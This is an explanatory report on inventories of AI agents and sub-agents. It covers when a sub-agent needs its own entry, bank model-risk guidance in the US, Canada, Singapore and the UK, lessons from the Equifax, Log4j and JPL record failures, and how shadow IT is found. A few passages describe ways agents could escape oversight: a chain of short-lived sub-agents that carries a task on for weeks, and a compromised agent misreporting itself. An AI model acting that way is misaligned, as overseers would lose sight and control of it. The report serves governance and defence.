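A range limits an agent only if software applies it or somebody checks it. AWS's maximum works because the software that starts the servers also applies the limit. Claude Code caps the number of sub-agents running at once but not the total in a session, so the furniture maker would need an alert on its logs to notice the 201st sub-agent of the day. The limit on tools is also weak for any agent with a shell, because the agent can write any tool it lacks. The range for such an agent has to specify accounts, folders and network addresses.

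### When a child or tool needs its own entry

The arrangement fails when a sub-agent stops being a temporary extension of its parent. Kubernetes has a precedent for this too. Pods that need lasting storage or a stable network name can have a "sticky identity" that they keep when they move to another machine.

Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* explains that the pods in a StatefulSet come from the same template but are not interchangeable. Microsoft recommends giving agents separate identities when investigators need to attribute actions to a particular agent, when agents have distinct responsibilities, or when staff create and remove them independently.

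Those criteria concern accounts, but they adapt well to inventory entries. A sub-agent needs its own entry if any of these statements is true:

1. It can use a tool, account, data source or model outside its parent's stated range.
2. It can still run, or run again, more than 24 hours after its parent created it.
3. A person or agent other than its parent can give it work.
4. Staff need to be able to change or stop it without stopping its parent.

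The first rule covers a Claude Code sub-agent whose definition connects it to an MCP server that its parent cannot use. It also covers a sub-agent that sends invoices to a second AI developer. A sub-agent with less access than its parent does not need an entry under this rule. The 24-hour limit in the second rule is a judgement, but it suits a company that scans daily. Anything that exists for longer will appear in a scan, and without an entry it will look like an unregistered agent.

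The new entry should describe the sub-agent's definition and where it is installed, so that repeated runs do not each need a new entry. If 1% of the 12,000 daily sub-agents meet one of the rules, that is 120 a day, or 43,800 a year. But if they all come from 15 saved definitions, the inventory grows only from 300 entries to 315.

Tools need a level of record between the log and a separate entry. If the invoice agent writes its part-number script and runs it once, the log is enough. If the agent saves the script for its own use, the script should be listed under tools in the agent's entry. The script needs a separate entry once another agent or a person relies on it, or if it has its own credentials. An MCP server can have one entry covering all its tools, as in AWS's registry, because one program holds the keys for all of them. A scheduled job that starts an agent needs an entry from the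 day it is created, because it will run even if its parent no longer exists.

The rules can still miss work that continues through a chain of short-lived sub-agents. One sub-agent might write notes to a shared file and start a successor, which reads the notes, continues the task and starts another. The task could run for weeks even though each sub-agent lasts only a few minutes. The invoice agent's range prevents this by forbidding sub-agents to start their own. Where a company allows longer chains, it should measure the 24 hours from the start of the first sub-agent in the chain. This requires the log to record each sub-agent's parent.

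## What do bank regulators expect an inventory to contain?

Banks kept inventories of models long before most organisations used AI. They use formulas to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a portfolio could lose in a bad month. Regulators call these formulas models, whether or not they involve AI. A mistake in one can misprice thousands of loans before anybody notices, so regulators want banks to know which models they have, who is responsible for each one and who has checked it. Large banks employ specialist teams for this work, and government examiners can ask to see the results. Countries differ on whether the AI model inside an agent counts as a "model" in the regulators' sense.

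### The American guidance of 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

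SR 11-7 asked banks to keep information on every model in use, under development or recently retired. Each business line could keep its own list, as long as one party maintained a list for the whole firm. Each entry was meant to give the model's purpose, its actual or expected use and any restrictions on that use. The regulators also suggested listing the model's inputs, outputs and components, which might include other models. The entry was also meant to record whether the model was working properly, when it was last updated, any exceptions from the bank's policy, who was responsible for developing and validating it, and the dates of past and planned validations. Validation checks that a model does what the bank relies on it to do, and is normally done by people who did not build the model.

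Under the guidance, a model variation that needed its own validation also got its own entry, with a cross-reference to the other variations. By that rule, the furniture maker's three identical copies of the invoice agent would share one entry, and a version with the power to release payments would need another. Installed copies weren't counted separately, because the regulators wanted to know whether a method was sound, which doesn't depend on where it runs.

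### The 2026 guidance and its exclusion of agents

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 covers the inventory in one short paragraph. The agencies call it "common industry practice" for banks to maintain comprehensive information on models under development or in use. They say an effective inventory holds enough information for a bank to understand the risks of its models individually and in aggregate. The guidance no longer lists the fields to record, calls for a party in charge of a firm-wide list, or mentions retired models.

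The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but according to a footnote they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If a bank lost money through a model that nobody knew was running, examiners could therefore object to the unsafe practice, but not to the missing inventory entry itself.

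The definition of a model is narrower too. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, and the list of theories it can draw on no longer includes mathematical ones. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, like that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Many of an agent's tools would fall outside this definition, such as the invoice agent's part-number script, which only looks up one code and returns another.

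In the guidance's third footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered. The agencies also say there that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool, process or system the guidance leaves out. A bank therefore still has to decide how to govern its agents, but the guidance does not specify whether to include them in its inventory.

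A single task can involve both systems that are in scope and systems that are not. For example, a bank's agent might collect a loan applicant's documents, send the figures to a conventional credit-scoring model, read the score and draft a refusal. Only the scoring model is in scope. A bank that records what uses each of its scoring models would still find this agent, but not one that works only with email and contracts.

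The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the model risk booklet from the OCC's handbook for examiners. The OCC promised in the bulletin that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather comments before they decide what to do, so the exclusion may be temporary.

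### What OCC examiners may look for

The OCC addressed agents on November 4, 2026, in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, so the term also covers ordinary chatbots. The bulletin introduced a framework that examiners can use to review a bank's AI. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

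The April guidance still covers other models, so the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components. Before deploying an agent, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do. The document may also cover who or what can invoke the agent, which data and systems it can access, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. The bank's inventory may link these limits to the agent's ownership, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. Under the governance component, a "complete inventory" may support oversight by the board and senior managers.

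This document comes closest of the American ones to describing the entry an agent needs. "Who or what may invoke it" covers a parent agent as well as a person, and a security team would look up the listed access and actions after a break-in. "Provenance" is less clear, because a bank could use that field to record the parent agent that created a saved sub-agent, or just the name of a vendor.

The OCC also gives a reason not to use technical sophistication to decide what belongs in an inventory. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The simple agent would probably not meet the April definition of a model, because it applies no statistical or economic theory. A bank that listed only systems meeting that definition would therefore miss the riskier one. The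 framework includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into tiers by the consequences of failure.

The two documents also differ on risks that build up across systems. In April the agencies called it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models and their reliance on common data or assumptions. In November the OCC said that its framework implied no requirement to aggregate AI risk, and that examiners should consider how AI contributes to existing categories, such as credit and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. This avoids duplicate reports, but a fault in an AI model shared by lending, payments and customer service could then appear as three modest problems in three reports. Morrison Foerster's summary does list concentrations among the things a bank may report internally.

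### Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) kept the detailed list of inventory fields that the American agencies dropped. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on May 1, 2027 and applies to all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies, in proportion to their size and risk. Institutions only have to inventory models whose inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, is more than negligible. To make that threshold workable, OSFI also asks them to identify and track every model in use or recently retired.

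The result is a short record for everything and a longer one for models that carry risk. For each model it identifies, an institution should keep at least six items: an ID, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin, such as in-house or vendor. Models in the inventory need eleven more:

- the version and the date it went into production
- the reviewer and the approver
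- dependencies on other things, and the sources of its data
- approved uses and known limitations
- the latest review, the next review and the monitoring status

OSFI wants the inventory to be "accurate, evergreen, and subject to robust controls". Evergreen means staff update it whenever a model or its use, rating or performance status changes. Institutions should also survey their business units periodically for new models. Institutions that exempt models from full governance because their risk is negligible need a process for approving and tracking the exemptions.

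OSFI does not mention agents by name, but it lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors that can affect its risk rating, and its definition of a model includes AI methods. The definition requires only that a model process input data "to generate results", which need not be numbers, so an agent's AI model fits it. It is less clear whether the agent itself counts as a separate model or as one use of the AI model inside it. A bank with 50 agents on one rented AI model could create 50 entries, or one entry with 50 approved uses. Only separate entries would give each agent its own owner and review date.

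Singapore's guidelines on AI risk explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on October 7, 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from October 7, 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability by October 7, 2028.

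MAS's November 2025 consultation draft called for an accurate and up-to-date inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The inventory would have to capture key attributes, and institutions would have to review regularly whether those attributes still suited newer kinds of AI. Such reviews are useful for agents, because a list of fields drawn up for credit models leaves out tools and permissions. The draft put the inventory among the risk management systems, so institutions will presumably need one in the first phase, a year before they must meet the standards for testing and change management.

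MAS has left some of the detail to industry. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed a handbook to go with the guidelines, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes that it covers how to build an inventory. Fintech News Singapore describes a separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when human oversight begins, and what to record about consequential decisions. Tan reports that MAS will consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance for agentic AI would be useful.

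The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. The statement took effect a year later for banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA asks these firms for a complete and accurate inventory that helps them identify sources of model risk and dependencies between models. Each entry should compare the model's intended use with its actual use and give the limits within which the firm expects it to perform acceptably. It should also cover assumptions, validation findings and the people responsible for the model.

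The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so an AI model that writes text can qualify. In SS1/23, the PRA also asks firms to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if those methods are not models. The OCC's simple agent with payment authority might be covered by this request if its rules were complex enough. SS1/23 does not discuss agents that start other agents.

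| Document | Scope | What the record should hold | Treatment of agents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to April 2026) | Models in use, under development or recently retired | Purpose, use and restrictions; inputs, outputs and components; people responsible; validation dates | Not mentioned | Guidance, now withdrawn |
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, SR 26-2 (US, April 2026) | Models under development or in use, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Enough to understand model risk individually and in aggregate | Excluded; banks choose their own controls | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone |
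| OCC, Bulletin 2026-54 (US, November 2026) | AI at banks the OCC supervises, chiefly generative and agentic | Permitted use, which a bank may link to ownership, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity | A main subject | Resource for examiners |
| OSFI, E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Models at all federally regulated financial institutions | Six items for every model; eleven more if its risk is not negligible | Not named, but AI methods count as models and autonomy can affect the rating | Supervisory expectations |
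| MAS guidelines (Singapore, from October 2027) | All AI at all financial institutions | Key attributes of AI use cases, systems or models (2025 draft) | Included; consultation on further guidance in 2027 | Supervisory expectations |
| PRA, SS1/23 (UK, since May 2024) | Models at banks and similar firms with approved internal capital models | Intended and actual use, operating limits, assumptions, validation findings, people responsible | Not named, but qualitative outputs count | Supervisory expectations |

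Although none of these documents is a statute, supervisors in Canada, Singapore and the UK can assess a bank against their expectations and press it to improve. The American agencies have said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from theirs.

### Which bank requirements suit agents

The fields about people need little change to work for agents. OSFI asks for an owner, a developer, a reviewer and an approver, while many agent inventories list only an owner. The extra names are useful because an employee can now build an agent in an afternoon. If the same name appears in all four fields, readers can see that nobody else has checked the agent.

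Recording a model's purpose also works for agents, particularly in the PRA's form. The furniture maker approved its invoice agent to match invoices and draft payments. If the logs show that purchasing staff have started asking it which suppliers to drop, its actual use has moved away from its intended use. The agent may match invoices well but give poor advice about suppliers. In SR 26-2, the American agencies likewise warn that even a sound conventional model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

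The dependencies field needs some adjustment for an agent with a shell because, unlike a credit model, the agent has no fixed list of inputs and tools. The field can instead list the AI models, data and services the agent can reach. A bank would then search the inventory for every agent that a faulty service might affect, and the logs for those it did affect.

Aggregate risk is the idea that applies best to agents, because they often share an AI model. But the bank has to record that shared dependency even for agents that look harmless. Suppose a Canadian bank treats each of its 400 agents as a model, judges 340 of them to carry negligible risk, and puts the other 60 in its inventory. Of the 340, 300 run on the same rented AI model, as do 50 of the 60 in the inventory. OSFI's minimum record includes dependencies only for models in the inventory, so if the developer withdrew that AI model,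 a search of the minimum records would find only 50 of the 350 affected agents. The bank could fix this by adding one field, the AI model's name, to the short record for each of the 340 agents.

The bank lists leave out some of what an agent's entry needs because they were designed for formulas, which do not log in to other systems. OSFI's seventeen items do not include accounts, permissions or instructions for stopping the model. When a bank retires a credit model, OSFI wants the bank to tell the people affected, keep the model and its documents for a set period, and watch for effects on other systems. These steps make sense for an agent too, but somebody also has to cancel its access keys. If a bank reused its existing model form for agents, it might not know how to switch an agent off, even though it would know who had approved it.

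### Validation before first use

Validation is the harder requirement to carry over, because it assumes that the bank will use the same thing that was tested. SR 26-2 states that validation generally happens before a model's first use. For a formula that predicts loan defaults, validators can examine the theory, run the formula on past loans and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If the formula passes, the bank can use that version until somebody changes it. The version number in the inventory then identifies exactly what the validators tested.

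An agent's AI model, instructions and tools can each change separately, so its inventory entry would need a version for each. A change to any of them could make the last validation out of date. A short-lived sub-agent may finish before anyone can validate it.

Bank regulators already deal with models that change. OSFI asks institutions to monitor version updates in the things a model depends on, and to have processes for AI that adjusts its own parameters. It also asks them to review a model whenever its algorithms, parameters or supporting components change. This would be difficult with agents because they would need review so often. Suppose reviewing an agent takes one person 15 working days, and each agent changes in some relevant way once a month. A bank with 300 agents would need 300 × 12 × 15 = 54,000 working days of review a year, or about 245 full-time reviewers at 220 days each.

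The bank could instead validate the range stated in the agent's entry, by testing the agent with the AI models, tools, data and kinds of sub-agent that it may use. Changes inside the range would trigger automatic tests, and only a change outside it would need a full review. If each agent needed two full reviews a year, the same bank would need 9,000 working days, or about 41 reviewers. The saving depends on the automatic tests detecting when an update has made the agent worse, which is difficult for open-ended work. Testers can easily check whether an invoice agent matched the right purchase order, but they would find it much harder to check whether a research agent left out something important.

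SR 26-2 does not apply to agents, but it contains a precedent for this approach. When an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest telling the people concerned about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks would routinely restrict and monitor sub-agents that nobody could validate in advance. The OCC's framework for examiners takes a similar approach. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the scope, frequency and independence of checks may be adapted to how fast a system changes, how unpredictable its outputs are, and how far it relies on continuously updated models.

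### Flexibility or a gap?

Banks have reasonable objections to detailed rules. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, raised many of them in its response to Singapore's draft. It warned that a register recording every attribute of every AI use case, model, system and third-party feature could create an "immense operational burden" and discourage banks from adopting AI. It also thought prescriptive rules might quickly become obsolete, and that the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning.

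ASIFMA also pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether several agents running on one AI system needed separate entries. It feared that separate entries could make the inventory unmanageable, and asked MAS for examples. It also asked whether banks should find their AI with automated discovery tools, signed statements from staff, or both. Without answers, two banks could follow the same sentence in the draft and produce inventories of very different sizes.

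Purchased software adds to the burden. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing the risks of third-party AI among the four key expectations in the final guidelines. ASIFMA had reported that most firms would prefer to limit the scope to AI they procure themselves, excluding AI that suppliers use to deliver a service. A bank can't realistically list every agent that its law firm or cleaning contractor runs. But exempting all suppliers would also exempt a payment processor whose agents handle the bank's customer data, so the supplier's access is a better test than whether the bank bought the AI directly.

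Although ASIFMA complained about burden, it still proposed the full set of attributes for higher-risk uses and a "minimal subset" for lower-risk ones. This is close to OSFI's approach, which has six items for every model and seventeen for those that carry risk. Both approaches would give a bank some record of a low-risk agent, which matters because an agent's risk can change in a minute when somebody gives it a new permission.

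The American exclusion goes further than this flexibility because it leaves open whether an agent needs any record at all, and it applies to the systems whose numbers can grow fastest. If a bank replaced a conventional credit model with an agent that made the same lending decisions, the work would leave the scope of SR 26-2 even though the customers, loans and possible losses stayed the same. Lending laws would still apply, but the guidance on inventories, validation and aggregate risk would not.

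The OCC's framework fills only part of the gap. It is for the OCC's own examiners, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise state-chartered banks. It also describes what a bank "may" do, so an examiner who found that a national bank had no list of its agents could ask about it but could not cite the framework as a standard the bank had failed to meet. The examiner would have to show that the bank's practices were unsafe or unlawful, which is easier after something has gone wrong.

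The agencies' caution is still understandable. Applying the old approach unchanged to agents would have required validations that were out of date within weeks, and banks might have produced the paperwork without making anything safer. That is a good reason to postpone rules on validation, but a weaker one for leaving agents out of the inventory. A bank can record an agent's owner, purpose, access and AI model without knowing how to validate it, and it will need that list whatever validation rules the agencies adopt.

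Large American banks may end up with such a list anyway. ASIFMA notes that many parent companies already keep a single global inventory with input from each region. A US bank with operations in Toronto and Singapore will have to meet Canadian expectations from May 2027 and Singaporean ones from October 2027. If the same agents also serve New York, keeping one inventory to the stricter standard would probably be less work than keeping separate records for those two offices.

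## Why have earlier inventories been wrong?

Official investigators have established what was missing from several inventories, why it was missing, and what the consequences were. In most cases, the organisation already had a list and a rule for keeping it up to date. None of these failures involved an AI agent, but their causes also apply to agents, and are in some respects easier to fix for agents.

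### Equifax's out-of-date mailing list

Equifax collects people's credit histories and sells reports on them to lenders and others. On March 8, 2017, the US government's computer emergency team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The flaw let attackers run commands on any system that used an affected version, including Equifax's online dispute portal, where people upload documents to challenge mistakes in their credit reports.

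Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Data Protection* (2018). The people who should have repaired the portal never received the message. Equifax also scanned its network a week after the flaw became public, but the scan missed the portal.

By March 10, unknown intruders had found the portal and confirmed that they could run commands on it, but they took no data. The theft began on May 13. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them move from the portal's three databases to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries over roughly 76 days.

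Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a type of electronic token, to read encrypted traffic. Its certificate had expired, so it let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. On July 29 an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate, inspection restarted, and the administrator saw signs of an intrusion. An inventory that recorded only that the device was installed would have been correct the whole time, but it would not have shown that encrypted traffic was going uninspected.

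Investigators disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach. Republicans on a congressional committee counted 19 months without a renewal, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

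The attackers reached personal data on at least 145.5 million people in the United States by GAO's count, and 148 million by the committee's. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and potentially up to $700 million, to settle with federal agencies and 50 states and territories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Equifax's security team had ordered staff to repair every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but that nobody checked whether they had.

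An accurate list of the systems running Struts, with their owners, might not have prevented the first intrusion, because it came only two days after the public warning. But Equifax had 66 days between the warning and the start of the theft. Equifax had other weaknesses too, and the attackers could not have gone so far if it had separated its databases and encrypted its passwords. GAO did not test Equifax's controls itself, and its account relies on Equifax's officials and the consultant the company hired.

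### Log4j, a component inside other products

Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let an attacker take control of a system by getting it to log a specially written message. Government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

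The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reported that nobody had a full list of the products that contain Log4j, and that the volunteers who maintain it don't know who uses it. If a company had bought an accounting program that contained another firm's reporting module, which in turn contained Log4j, its list of purchased software could be complete and still not show that the accounting program was vulnerable. Common scanning methods also had trouble finding Log4j because it was buried in other components.

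In theory, developers can solve this problem by supplying each product with a software bill of materials, which lists its components. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used these lists, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Developers described components in different ways and left out version numbers, which made the lists hard for software to process.

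Version numbers mattered a great deal in this case. The first patched version came out on December 10. By December 28, researchers had reported four more flaws, and the maintainers had issued three more versions to fix them. A team that recorded a system as "Log4j updated" on December 11 would have had an unreliable entry within days.

One federal cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 18 people's work for a year at 1,800 hours each. That total includes repairs, so only part of it resulted from not knowing where Log4j was. The work also delayed other tasks, such as fixing other vulnerabilities.

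The attacks seem to have done less damage than many experts predicted. The board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure, although it warned that many organisations do not collect data on exploitation. Much of the known burden therefore came from finding and repairing vulnerable copies. That work may continue for some time, because the board expects such copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

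The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had mature processes for managing their assets, but the board found few such organisations. Israel's National Cyber Directorate combined vulnerability scans, a detailed database of systems and their settings, and data from internet providers. It fixed successful break-ins quickly, though its representatives credited this to having the right people and resources. The board recommended that every organisation keep an accurate inventory of equipment and applications. Industry experts cautioned that cataloguing software down to the level of Log4j could take too much labour to be practical.

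### The unregistered computer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, had stricter registration rules than most companies. Every device that could join the network had to be in a central database, and only registered and approved devices could use the internal network. To register a device, a system administrator asked the assets staff for a tag number, asked for the device to be imported into the database, and then linked it to a security plan. Administrators were supposed to update the database weekly.

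For *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019), the NASA Office of Inspector General examined 13 systems managed by 11 administrators. Eight administrators kept their own spreadsheets and copied the information into the database from time to time. One told the auditors that the database's update function sometimes failed, and that he later forgot to enter the new devices.

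The auditors chose the 13 systems using government vulnerability scans and reports of critical systems on the network. They then looked for each one in JPL's register of applications that people outside the laboratory could reach. Four were not properly recorded. After the auditors reported this, JPL cut off outside access to one, created a record for another and corrected the records of the remaining two. The auditors chose the systems by judgement rather than at random, so readers cannot assume that 31% of all JPL's records were wrong.

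Missing records mattered because JPL used the register to warn administrators about security problems and to schedule routine scans of applications. An unregistered application could miss the scan that might have drawn attention to it. JPL also scanned the whole network for vulnerabilities at least once a month, but such a scan exposes an unregistered device only if somebody compares the results with the register.

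In April 2018 JPL discovered that an attacker had been moving around its network for about ten months. The attacker got in by targeting a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that nobody had authorised for the network, and took about 500 megabytes of data from 23 files. Two of the files held Mars mission information that is subject to US arms export controls.

The attacker also reached two of JPL's three main networks. NASA's Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight, disconnected from JPL's shared gateway in May because its security staff feared the attacker could reach Johnson's systems. It reconnected in November, but by March 2019 it had not resumed using all the communications data that came through JPL.

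Registering the Raspberry Pi would not by itself have kept the attacker out, because the attacker was using an outside partner's compromised account and JPL had not properly separated the systems behind its gateway. But registration would have led to a review, and a reviewer could have refused the device or made sure somebody maintained it.

### Registers filled in for a distant authority

Equifax and JPL would both have benefited from accurate lists of their own systems. Organisations that fill in a register for a government body may benefit less, and the results have often been poor.

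*Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, December 2023) examined the AI use-case inventories that US federal agencies keep under Executive Order 13960. Twenty of the 23 agencies had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as how far a project had progressed. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

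Inventories can grow without anyone knowing whether they have become more complete. In a July 2025 report on generative AI, GAO found that the number of AI uses listed by 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The totals alone don't show whether the agencies adopted much more AI, became better at reporting what they already had, or both.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. In a 2024 trial, before the law applied, the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets put almost 1,000 registers through 116 data quality checks. Of these registers, 6.5% passed every check, and half of the rest failed fewer than five.

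The 6.5% figure makes the registers look worse than they were. A register with an independent 97.67% chance of passing each of the 116 checks would have only a 6.5% chance of passing them all (0.9767 to the power of 116). The actual errors were more concentrated than this calculation assumes, since nearly half of the registers failed five checks or more.

In another respect, the figure may make the registers look better than they are. These checks can detect an empty field or an invalid code, but a bank that leaves out a supplier altogether can still pass all of them. How much this matters depends on what the register is for. In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, using the registers firms had submitted that year. A supplier that serves hundreds of banks will stand out even if dozens of them forget to list it. But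 if a small supplier had a security flaw, supervisors would need to find every bank that used it, and they would fail to warn any bank that had left it out.

### Six causes, and what agents change

People had to enter most of these records by hand. Keeping such records is much harder with agents, because they can appear and disappear between updates. With a weekly update like JPL's, an agent that exists for two days has a 29% chance of being there when somebody updates the list.

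But the software that starts an agent can record it at the same moment, which was never possible when somebody plugged in a Raspberry Pi. The software can automatically record the time, the AI model, the account and the parent agent, but not who will answer for the agent or why the company wants it. A language model could draft the purpose from the agent's instructions and recent logs, and a person could correct it. The agent should not be the only source for its own entry, because a fault or an attacker that changes what the agent does may also change how it describes itself.

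Even when a record is easy to fill in, people neglect it if it doesn't help them. The JPL administrators presumably kept their own spreadsheets because they used them, whereas the official database meant another procedure to follow and a repair ticket when a scan found a problem. An employee who builds an agent in an afternoon is in a similar position. Registering it may mean filling in a form, going through a review and possibly being refused, while the security team gets most of the benefit. Agents make this problem worse because they allow more employees to create something worth registering.

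Sub-agents largely avoid this problem because the harness will log each one whether or not anyone finds the record useful. But the people who build agents need to get something in return for keeping the inventory accurate. At the furniture maker, it could show the head of accounts payable when the invoice agent last ran and how many payments it drafted. A wrong entry would then inconvenience its owner, who would have a reason to correct it.

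Unclear definitions are harder to overcome, and agents make them worse. Federal agencies had trouble deciding what counted as AI, and a company now also has to decide which AI systems count as agents. Suppose an employee at the furniture maker has a script that sends customer complaints to an AI model and saves a summary of each one. The script is not an agent, because the model doesn't choose any steps and has no tools. It becomes an agent if the employee later lets the model decide which customers to refund and issue the refunds. That change may take only a few minutes.

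Better logs can record that the script called a model 40 times yesterday, but somebody still has to decide whether it belongs in the inventory. The furniture maker could reduce the risk by listing every program that calls an AI model and marking which ones are agents. The complaints script would then already be in the inventory when it changed, though somebody would still need to correct its entry.

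Log4j is the clearest example of a hidden dependency, and agents add more. An agent's model can change between requests, and purchased software can call AI models that the customer never chose. A developer can list a finished program's components before shipping it, but an agent may select its tools while it works.

But agents leave a better record of what they use. Log4j ran unnoticed inside other programs, whereas a harness can log every tool call. If an MCP server had a flaw, the furniture maker could search the logs for every agent that had called it. The search could miss agents that rarely use the server. If logs are kept for 30 days, an agent that calls the server once every 90 days has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in them. The logs also record only the call, so if the MCP server contained a vulnerable copy of Log4j, the furniture maker would still need a list of the server's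 components to find it.

Entries also go out of date when nobody removes or renews them, as happened with Equifax's mailing list. At JPL, waivers let administrators leave a security problem unrepaired. Staff were supposed to review the waivers every year but did not, so some remained in force after they had become unnecessary. Outdated entries are likely to accumulate faster with agents because people can create and abandon agents so easily. Suppose a company always has 300 agents in use, and each lasts a year on average. About 25 end and are replaced each month, so if nobody deletes any entries, after a year the inventory will have about 600, half of them for agents that no longer exist.

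Software can record when each agent was last active. The company could then ask the owner of any agent inactive for 60 days whether it is still needed. It should not delete the entry automatically, because an agent that prepares quarterly accounts is normally inactive for longer than that. If the owner says the agent is no longer needed, somebody should close its account before deleting the entry.

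The last cause is the lack of an independent check, which allowed the other errors to persist. JPL's auditors found wrong records by starting from lists the administrators had not written. Equifax ran a scan, but it missed the portal, and nobody separately confirmed that staff had carried out the repair order. The expired certificate is a further warning, because a monitoring device that can't read the traffic raises no alarms and so looks the same as a working one when nothing is wrong.

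Agents leave more independent records to check an inventory against than office equipment does. They log in to systems, and most of them call an AI model that somebody has to pay for. If the furniture maker's AI developer bills it for $10,000 in a month, and the agents in its inventory account for $8,000, the other $2,000 came from something else. It may be one busy unregistered agent, 50 small ones, or staff using a chatbot. This check misses any agent whose model runs on an employee's own laptop, because that produces no bill. Comparing the inventory with the platform registry it was copied from doesn't help either, because any agent missing from the registry will be missing from both.

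## How do organisations find agents that nobody registered?

Companies were searching for unapproved software and cloud services long before they had AI agents. IT departments call these shadow IT, which NCSC's 2023 guide *Shadow IT* defines as unknown assets that staff use for business purposes. The guide says employees turn to them when they run out of storage, cannot share a file with another company, or find the approval process too slow. Few of these employees mean any harm or try to hide what they use, and the older search methods rely on that.

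### Searching for shadow IT

Organisations usually start with network records. Before a computer connects to a website, it normally requests the site's numeric address from a domain name system (DNS) server. A company that logs these requests can see which laptops looked up a file-sharing site. A cloud access security broker is a product that compares traffic logs with a catalogue of known cloud services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 entries, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that the product cannot discover a service missing from the catalogue.

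Sign-on records list the outside services that staff log in to with their work accounts, but not services for which an employee created a separate password. Expense claims can reveal some of the missing services, since someone who pays $20 a month for a work tool usually wants the money back. A claim for a coding agent is clear evidence that someone bought one, but not of what the agent can access, and free tools produce no claims.

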